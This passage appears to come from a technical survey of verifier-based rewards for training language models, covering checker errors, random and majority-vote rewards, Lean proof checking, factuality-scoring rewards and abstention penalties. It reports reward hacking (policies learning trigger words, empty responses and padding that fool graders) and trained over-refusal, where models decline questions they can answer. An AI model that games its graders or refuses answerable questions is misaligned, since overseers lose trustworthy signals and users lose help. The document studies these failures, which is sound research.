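The formula doesn't account for several effects of reward errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Slower learning also lowers the final score if developers stop after a fixed number of steps. In one study with a fixed number of steps, random errors lowered the score by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Two verifiers with the same J can also differ in their effect. In a coding experiment, the policy scored 20.8 without errors. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

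### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The calculation of J assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is right. In practice, these errors often depend on what the response looks like, which the policy can change.

Suppose a checker passes any response that contains a certain word, and 1% of wrong responses happen to contain it. If the checker makes no other errors, J is 0.99, and it would look nearly perfect in an audit before training. But responses with the word always get a reward of 1, so training makes the word more common. Once the policy writes it every time, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero. Every response in a group then gets the same reward, so right answers have no advantage over wrong ones.

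Egashira and colleagues ran this experiment on arithmetic tasks, as Gupta and Joshi report. A policy trained with an accurate checker ended up answering 85.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 0.6% for one trained with a checker that also passed any response containing the word "python". When the trigger was a polite opening word instead, the policy stalled at 64.3%. When the checker rewarded a trigger only half the time, the policy did not adopt it. The damage depended on how much better responses with the trigger scored than the others, and on how often the policy used the trigger to begin with, because a policy that never produces a trigger has no chance to learn it.

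Researchers have also seen this happen with unaltered judges. In one set of ten training runs on mathematics, five collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Training the judge further on the patterns that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search found other patterns that sometimes fooled it.

Other systematic errors do less damage. Tests for short programs that let some wrong programs pass raised the reward during training but left accuracy on stricter tests almost unchanged, apparently because the policy found no way to produce more of those wrong programs. Mistakes in the answer key that matched the model's own mistakes lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of it was. False negatives can also change behaviour. When a checker rejected correct answers in English,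 a policy learned to give them in Chinese.

This makes the direction of an error as important as its frequency. When rule-based checkers err, they mostly reject right answers, which wastes training. In one study, using a small language model to recheck a rule-based checker's rejections improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Replacing the rule-based checker with a judge would also accept more of the right answers, but it might add false positives that the policy could learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

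### The dispute over random rewards

Training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1 points it gained from correct rewards. Random rewards should not improve the policy, because right and wrong responses receive the same reward on average, which makes J zero. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

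One explanation is clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the policy's probabilities. The researchers who reported the effect argue that clipping tends to strengthen what the model already does most often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, and if that style gets more answers right, strengthening it would raise the score even if the reward didn't favor correct answers.

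Others blame contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The random-reward gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition exam.

A third group attributes the gains from random rewards to the strength of the model. It calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a signal. It also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen alone could not explain.

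The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute is unresolved, though the reconstruction test casts doubt on the MATH-500 gain. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. A higher benchmark score after RLVR therefore does not show that the reward depended on the truth. Most of the evidence about verifier errors has a related weakness, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

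### Rewards from a majority vote

Some developers train without an answer key. The policy answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every response that agrees with it earns a reward of 1. The fact can affect this reward only through the text that the policy has already learned from, so if most of the policy's answers repeat a misprint from that text, the reward will favour the misprint.

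Most of the rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 15 and a policy gives 12 twice and then 5, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 44. The label is 12 because it is the most common answer, but the other six responses are also wrong and correctly earn 0. In the study that introduced this method for language models, 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, while 92% of the rewards were. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME exam from 12.9% to 40.2%, although contamination is suspected for that exam too.

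The example also shows how the method breaks down. Training makes the majority answer more common, and once six of the eight responses give 12, six of the eight rewards are wrong. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which every self-generated reward of this kind eventually led to collapse in long training on large problem sets.

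Average accuracy can hide part of the damage from training on majority votes. Across three models, the policy lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%. Overall accuracy still stayed flat or rose, because the policy became more consistent on the problems it could still solve.

A little outside information helps a lot. Supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random. Another team rewarded the majority answer only if it had a formal proof, and three models trained this way did about as well as when they were trained with the real answers. In one comparison, the average score across nine benchmarks was 35.40 with the proofs and 35.56 with the real answers.

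### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, so a response that does this gets full marks under an answer key. But crossing out matching digits fails on nearly every other fraction. For example, it also turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. A key that covers many different problems therefore penalises bad methods on average, even though it cannot identify one in any single response. It does this less well for yes-or-no questions, where a bad method is right half the time.

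Whether a verifier makes an error by accepting a right answer that rests on bad steps depends on what the developers wanted. Gupta and Joshi note that it is a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning. One logic benchmark asked models to infer a rule from examples, but its checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels case by case instead of finding a rule. Such a list can pass the checker but is useless for labeling a new case. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

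Developers can reward the reasoning itself with a process reward model, which scores each step. But these models are also learned graders with their own biases. When researchers trained a policy against one and then rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of what the policy had learned was wording.

There is some evidence that training on answers also improves reasoning. Tu and colleagues cite work in which RLVR improved scores more on a measure that required both a correct answer and valid steps than on a measure of answers alone. They add that this result came from settings designed to reward the process, and that the written steps need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. They also cite cases in which accuracy rose while models repeated flawed steps or wrote reasoning that did not match their final answer.

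### Proof checking

A proof checker checks each step of a mathematical proof, so invalid reasoning fails even when the conclusion is true. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most prominent program for checking proofs this way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a Lean proof must include the obvious steps that a proof written for people skips. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts or rejects the proof.

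The proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 show how much such a check can establish. The problem concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of many such products, with a minus sign on some of those in the determinant. One can compute the determinant quickly using only additions and multiplications. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that this is impossible for the permanent, and VP ≠ VNP is the general form of that conjecture.

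On 23 November Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's result: computing the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

operations, where Ω hides a constant factor. Any polynomial $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually exceeds k log n whatever k is, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. Nobody could have confirmed this by trying out methods of calculation, because there are infinitely many.

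According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's proof has about 440,000 lines. Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond the standard journals normally apply.

Mathematical facts cannot vary, so testing whether this check depends on the truth again means varying the question. Aaronson mentions a suitable variation, which is to use number systems where adding and subtracting are the same operation. In those systems the permanent equals the determinant, so it is easy to compute and the lower bound is false. A sound checker must accept a valid proof of the bound for ordinary numbers and reject every purported proof of it for those systems, however similar the two texts look. Answer keys and judges don't come with a comparable guarantee.

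However, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement in the code is false. A policy could therefore never earn a reward for proving it, but could earn one for refuting it with a one-line proof.

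That slip is easy to see, but others can be hard to spot in definitions. A mathematician would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to read the formal statement of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. Code published with a paper can also mislead readers. OpenAI published 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Training sets can themselves contain faulty statements. An audit of five theorem-proving benchmarks, which Gupta and Joshi cite, reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements so empty that anything proves them and others that nobody could prove.

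In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not match the written one. If the Lean statement of the theorem is faithful, the accepted proof still proves it. But a reward for successful translation could go to a written proof that contains a mistake.

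The kernel can also have bugs. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had skipped a check and could be made to accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. An independent checker also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug in a version that was a week old. Lean's developers proposed a kernel fix one hour after the formal report and released it after a review.

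De Moura takes the episode as support for independent checkers, since the false proof had to exploit two separate bugs. But Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival system, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. For training, the bug is an extreme example of an exploitable false positive. It was very rare and hard to find, but a policy that found it could have earned full reward on every theorem.

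### Whether provability is correspondence

A proof shows that a statement follows from axioms. If the axioms are true and the rules of logic never lead from truth to falsehood, the statement is also true, but a proof checker does not test whether the axioms are true. Philosophers disagree about what would make them true. Platonists hold that mathematical statements describe abstract objects, so for them a proof is evidence that the statement fits the facts about those objects. Some formalists hold that a mathematical statement is true just when it follows from the axioms, so on their view rewarding a system for proofs rewards it for truth.

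Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 makes the formalist position harder to defend. It shows that any consistent system with explicit axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers neither provable nor refutable. If each such statement is still either true or false, as most mathematicians assume, then some true statements have no proof in the system. A proof checker for that system can never reward a proof of them, and no improvement to the software could remove these false negatives.

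Recent work provides a partial guarantee against false positives. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a new kernel that Claude wrote under close human supervision and proved consistent. If set theory is consistent, everything the kernel accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a structure in which all the accepted statements hold together. The older official kernel checked this proof, so the guarantee still depends partly on the program the new kernel was meant to improve on.

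Consistency is weaker than truth, since a consistent system can have false axioms, but for many theorems it is enough to ensure that a proved statement is true. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, particular numbers would violate it. A computer could confirm this by multiplication, and Lean could prove that the numbers were a counterexample. If Lean also proved the theorem, it would be inconsistent. So if Lean is consistent and the theorem is stated correctly, a Lean proof means that no calculation will find a counterexample. A similar argument applies to the lower bound on the permanent once its constants are written out, because a single method that used too few operations would refute it.

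None of this applies to facts outside mathematics. A developer could take Edith Marlow's birth date, 14 March 1931, from an obituary and add it as an axiom. Lean would correctly accept a proof that she turned 21 in 1952, even if the obituary had misprinted the date.

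## Rewards that check factual claims in long answers

An answer key works for a question about Edith Marlow's birthday but not for a request for her biography, because good biographies can include different facts and word them in many ways. To grade long answers for truth, researchers have written programs that check them one claim at a time. They first used the scores to compare models and later used them as rewards in training.

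### From an answer to a score

Most of these programs follow the steps that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search finds passages that may bear on each claim. FActScore searches Wikipedia, while later programs such as SAFE and VeriScore search the web through Google.
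3. A language model acting as judge reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
4. The program combines the verdicts into a score.

How a program splits an answer into claims affects the score. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that SAFE turned a remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, opinions and fiction.

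Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the judge finds supported. FActScore reports only precision, S/T, and leaves out refusals. Measuring recall properly would require a list of everything the answer should have included, which rarely exists. SAFE and VeriScore instead set a target number of supported claims, K, and combine the two measures:

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

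Suppose a model writes a short biography of Edith Marlow with ten claims. Six are true, and web pages support them. One gives her birthday as 14 March, which matches a misprint in her newspaper obituary. One, that she kept bees, is true, but no web page mentions it. The model invented the other two. The judge finds support for the first six and the wrong birthday, so precision is 0.7. With K = 20, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47. With K = 10, recall and F1 are both 0.7.

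The choice of K can affect a score as much as the choice of model. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 on SAFE's benchmark with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims the tested models make, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Under either rule, a model's score depends partly on which other models the researchers tested.

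Seven of the ten claims in the example are true, so the precision is correct even though the judge was wrong about two of them. Errors that cancel out do little harm when researchers compare models, but training on the same verdicts would encourage the model to state the misprinted birthday and discourage it from mentioning the bees. Min and colleagues found that the best automatic versions of FActScore came within two percentage points of human checkers' scores for a whole model, but they warn that the program is less reliable on individual claims.

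### Support in place of truth

Edith Marlow's true birthday can affect this score only through what the newspaper printed. The claim about bees would have counted as unsupported whether or not she kept any, so the score for that claim does not depend on the truth at all.

Min and colleagues made this substitution deliberately because sources can conflict. They ask whether a source that users trust supports a claim. Their definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because they thought these fit the assumptions reasonably well. Even so, when they examined 30 claims that human checkers had marked unsupported, they found that three had been marked wrongly. One of the three was a claim that a man worked for a certain newspaper. The checkers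 rejected it because his Wikipedia page did not mention the job, but the newspaper's page did.

Search results leave a claim unsettled far more often than they contradict it. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and did not settle the rest. VeriScore counts both contradicted and unsettled claims as unsupported, so a low score can mean that an answer is false or just obscure. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. Song and colleagues searched at length and found no evidence for or against it.

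A judge does much worse without passages to read. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT, without passages, whether claims by an older model, InstructGPT, were true, its verdicts implied a precision of 82.1%. With retrieved passages, that figure fell to 47.6%, much closer to the 42.5% that human checkers found using Wikipedia.

Agreement with a supplied document is called faithfulness, and the misprinted obituary shows that an answer can be faithful but false, or unfaithful but true. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a subtler example. Someone asks when the novel *1984* was written, a document correctly says that it was published in 1949, and the model answers that George Orwell wrote it in 1949, although he wrote it in 1948. A careful judge would notice that the document gives only the publication date, but one that looked for matching names and numbers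 would accept the answer.

### Five ways to turn the checks into training

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports an independent attempt to rebuild five methods that train models to be more factual. All five check facts in some way, but each also rewards other things.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had found that ordinary fine-tuning and preference training often made models state more falsehoods, partly because training on unfamiliar facts encourages invention. FLAME therefore fine-tunes the model on its own answers to factual requests. It then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response in each stored pair relative to the worse one. For factual requests, the better response is the one with the higher precision:

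$$r=\frac{S}{T}$$

This favours brevity. Cutting Edith Marlow's biography down to three well-supported claims would raise its score from 0.7 to 1.

*FactAlign* (2024) leans the other way. It labels a response desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and also labels individual sentences. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}}$$

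where the first term makes desirable responses more probable and undesirable ones less so, and the second does the same for sentences. With K at 100, length can make up for errors. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 has an F1 of 0.43, while one with 40 out of 80 has 0.44, although half of its claims failed the check.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, check the model's reasoning as well as its final answer:

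$$r=r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{correct}}+r_{\text{fact}}$$

The format term is +1 or −1. The second term is +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The last term is the share of claims in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports, so it is at most 1 and cannot outweigh the difference between a right and a wrong answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) similarly adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for the answer. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, KnowRL cut one model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while the share of right answers stayed at about 1.7%. The model had learned to decline more often, which may be useful.

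Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran VeriScore during reinforcement learning, after cutting the time it takes to check a response from two minutes to under five seconds. Amatya and colleagues call their method FactGRPO. A response in the wrong format scores −1, and any other scores

$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,w$$

where w is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are there because Chen and colleagues had seen models exploit simpler rewards. When they rewarded only precision, answers became shorter. Rewarding detail too led to padding. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

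*FAITH* (2026) focuses on short questions. It samples several answers to estimate whether the model knows the answer and whether its response reflects what it knows, then adds that estimate to the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the model receives an extra +2, +1, −1 or −2 depending on which of the four combinations applies. In the labels for its reward model, an answer also counts as correct if the reference answer contains it, so "March" could pass when the reference is "14 March 1931".

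### The 2026 reproduction

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting, but none reproduced completely. FLAME made biographies 2.6 points more accurate than ordinary training did, compared with 5.6 points in the original paper. But a judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinarily trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%, so the claim that FLAME improved factuality without reducing helpfulness did not hold up. The model that FactAlign's developers released scored 2.7 points higher than the model they started from, but one that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves scored 2.6 points lower. They had left out a mixture of general preference data, which may explain the drop.

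KnowRL's released model matched the published improvement, but the improvement meant little. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. However, it refused 93% of the 500, up from 10%, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two.

In a run of 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, FactGRPO raised the precision of biographies by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper. The answers also became less detailed, whereas those in the paper became more detailed. A run this short is weak evidence of what full training would do. FAITH gained 0.33 points on questions whose answers the model had supposedly learned, compared with 1.20 for the comparable version in its paper. That version omits the final retrieval stage, which accounts for most of FAITH's published gain of about ten points.

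The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and gave the resulting models the same tests. The "untrained" model in the table is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before this training. The last column counts only claims that are both supported and relevant to the request, with K = 20.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Precision | F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
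| Untrained | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

No method was significantly better overall than the untrained model. FAITH's precision on relevant claims was significantly higher, but only because its biographies were about three words long. FactGRPO's small lead in the last column was significant with K = 20 but not with K = 23. No method improved significantly on SimpleQA or on a set of general factual requests.

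### What the rewards encouraged

Under the FactGRPO formula, true but irrelevant claims can earn a reward. In the released settings, the term for detail is switched off and the judge's preference adds at most 0.1. Edith Marlow's biography, with seven supported claims out of ten, would score 7/11, or 0.64, and 0.74 if the judge preferred it to the reference. Adding ten true statements about surveying would raise the score to 17/21, or 0.81, even if the judge then preferred the reference.

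The trained model wrote answers of this kind. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote that it might have no information about him, explained what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 for factual precision. That answer came from a run without the relevance term, but a second run with the term gave much the same results. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the other methods that produced long answers included such claims at least as often. The reward clearly allows padding, but this short run does not show that the reward increased it.

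KnowRL's reward worked badly on long requests for practical reasons. The model never produced the expected format, and the fact check looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which open questions do not supply. That left the judge's overall verdict as the only useful signal. Biographies became longer and less precise. FAITH's brevity seems to come mostly from fine-tuning on short reference answers. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 at that stage, before reinforcement learning began.

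The supervised stage also produced most of the effect in the other methods. The later step, whether reinforcement learning or training on stored preferences, changed accuracy on short questions by less than one point. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's responses with every method's reward, FLAME's reward gave higher scores to the untrained model's responses than to those of the model trained with FLAME.

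Pairs of preferred and rejected responses can teach style even when the preferred answer is always correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, paired reference answers with a model's own answers and found that about two-thirds of the model's answers were factually right. Ordinary training would make those answers less likely because of their length or wording. They instead reverse the preference in pairs where the model's answer is right and give each reversed pair a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of all pairs with a real factual error. If two of five pairs have an error, the weight is 2/3, and the total push toward the reference style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This improved accuracy where ordinary DPO had not. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. The method also relies on a judge model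 to identify the errors.

### How much the reproduction can show

The results come from one small model, four English test sets and a single training run per method. Amatya and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, instead of the whole network, and mostly trained for less time than the original developers did. They also changed some methods in ways that could matter. For example, FLAME was designed to fine-tune a model on its own answers, but in the shared comparison its examples came from Llama 2 70B and from people. The study is therefore good evidence that the published gains do not transfer easily to a new setting, but only weak evidence that the methods could not work with more training.

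Its measurements are also uncertain, as its authors stress. When VeriScore was run twice on the same responses, it extracted different lists of claims from more than half of them. For biographies, the choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of training method did. Checking them against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

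Two authors also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted as supported, but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore, like most rule-based checkers for mathematics, therefore errs mainly by rejecting what it should accept. The two authors checked only whether the evidence supported each claim, so they could not detect errors in the web pages.

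### Rewarding coverage along with precision

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, report better results with a method from Baidu that aims to make a model state more of what it already knows. Before reinforcement learning, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, split them into claims and check these against Wikipedia. Supported claims form a checklist for that question. Supported and refuted claims also train a small reward model to predict whether a new claim is true. Claims that Wikipedia does not settle stay out of both, so the method does not directly teach the reward model that an unrecorded fact is false. The main part of the reward is

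$$\kappa R_{\text{recall}}+\gamma R_{\text{precision}}+\mu R_{\text{truth}}$$

Recall is the share of all checklist items that the response states correctly. Precision is the share of the checklist items it addresses that it gets right. The last term is the reward model's average score for all claims in the response. Smaller terms cover style, length and format.

With this reward, the FActScore of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, and its recall on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, rose from 0.61 to 0.78. Using only the truth term raised FActScore further, to 69.6%, but recall on another benchmark, LongWiki, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. The checklist kept the model from improving its accuracy by saying less.

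These gains started from a model without chat training. When Li and colleagues applied the method to the chat version, which is closer to the starting point in the reproduction study, FActScore rose only from 61.1% to 65.0%. LongFact precision rose from 0.79 to 0.81 and recall from 0.41 to 0.69, so most of the benefit was in coverage. Amatya and colleagues did not test this method.

This reward depends on the facts mainly through the Wikipedia check before training. After that, the reward model judges new claims without looking anything up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the original model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes. They count on the Wikipedia check to catch those mistakes, but it would miss a misprint that Wikipedia had copied.

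### Training a grader to doubt its documents

Ma and colleagues, working with Tencent's WeChat, trained a reward model to keep faithfulness and truth apart. Human annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as faithful or unfaithful to the supplied documents. A different annotator then judged whether the sentence was correct, using web searches and reference works, and wrote down a reason. The reward model learned to produce the same sequence: faithfulness, then reasoning, then correctness. In a further round of reinforcement learning, it earned

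$$r=c+0.5f$$

for each sentence, where c and f reflect whether it had judged correctness and faithfulness as the annotators did. It also received a bonus for catching incorrect sentences, because 87% of the sentences were correct and a model could otherwise do well by approving everything.

This grader identified incorrect sentences better than the other graders did, but still not well. Its F1 score on them was 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a model trained on correctness labels alone.

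As a reward for training another model, it worked best when combined with a separate model that predicts which answers people find useful. With both rewards, the number of entirely correct answers rose from 48 to 59 on 94 difficult search queries, and from 66 to 86 on 100 questions from a public Chinese dataset. Rewarding correctness alone gave 50 and 84, and usefulness alone gave 53 and 76. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, using human notes about known mistakes for the difficult queries. With so few questions, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

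The Baidu and Tencent experiments used open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the tests of the five rebuilt methods used models with at most 70 billion. These results do not establish how well claim-checking rewards work in the much larger models that companies deploy. Unlike the other methods, Tencent's grader can reject a sentence that its documents support. But it could reject Edith Marlow's misprinted birthday only if it had learned the real date from another source.

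## Rewards for stated confidence, abstention and forecasts

Developers can use answer keys and claim checks to grade what a model asserts. They can also reward a model for abstaining when it does not know the answer, or for stating how likely its answer is to be right. Either approach changes when guessing increases a model's reward, but someone or something still has to decide which answers are right.

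### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even guessing a random date for Edith Marlow's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

Now let a wrong answer cost L points. The average score for answering becomes

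$$p-L(1-p)=(1+L)\,p-L$$

which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace this threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, it gives:

| Penalty L | Threshold | Average score for answering at p = 0.4 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | Answer |
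| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | Abstain |

The right value of the penalty L depends on how much harm an error does. A penalty of 3 points suits a user for whom one wrong answer cancels out three right ones. Any penalty above 1/364 of a point is enough to discourage random guesses at a birthday. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state such penalties in their instructions.

Abstaining can also earn credit. If it earns *a* points, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (*a* + *L*)/(1 + *L*), so more credit makes abstaining worthwhile at higher levels of confidence.

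### TruthRL's three-valued reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with L = 1, so a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. It used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Training therefore makes abstention more likely in a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, where the average is −0.75, and less likely in a group of six right answers and two abstentions, where it is +0.75.

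Their headline result is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents to read:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Wei and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, and they report that hallucination fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1, which suggests that most of the abstentions replaced errors. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time. Without retrieved documents, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and right answers from 40.1% to 38.7%.

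Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstention −0.5 or +0.5 points, which moves the threshold from 50% to 25% or 75%. The model abstained on 15.4% of questions with the lower threshold and 33.7% with the higher one. They concluded that zero credit works best, but they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the average reward when abstention earns zero. If each abstention counted as half a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2.

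A penalty for errors also makes a faulty checker more damaging. With a right-or-wrong reward, rejecting some right answers mostly slows learning. With L = 1, if the checker rejects a share ρ⁻ of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, answering pays only when

$$p\,(1-\rho^-)>\tfrac12$$

If a checker rejects more than half of right answers, abstaining is therefore the better choice even for a model that is certain to be right. This may explain why Wei and colleagues' model refused nearly everything when they replaced their language-model verifier with a rule-based one. Its wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but it got almost nothing right.

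### When models refuse too much

If a model refuses every question, as KnowRL's nearly did, its reward no longer depends on the truth at all.

Che and colleagues showed that training can make a model abstain even from questions it can answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering a separate set of easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers made it answer those questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

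The hard questions had taught the model a general habit of refusing, which it unlearned slowly because reinforcement learning makes only small adjustments when one of two actions is rare. If the model answers with probability a, the adjustment is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a = 0.001. The effect of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks by the same factor, so it cannot pull the model back either. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the collapse looks like progress. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

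GRPO can also cancel the penalty that developers chose. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty L is. With L = 9, the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. At 60%, answering loses 3 points on average, but the average advantage is 0.6 × 2.65 − 0.4 × 2.65 = +0.53, so training encourages the answer, as it would at any confidence above 50%.

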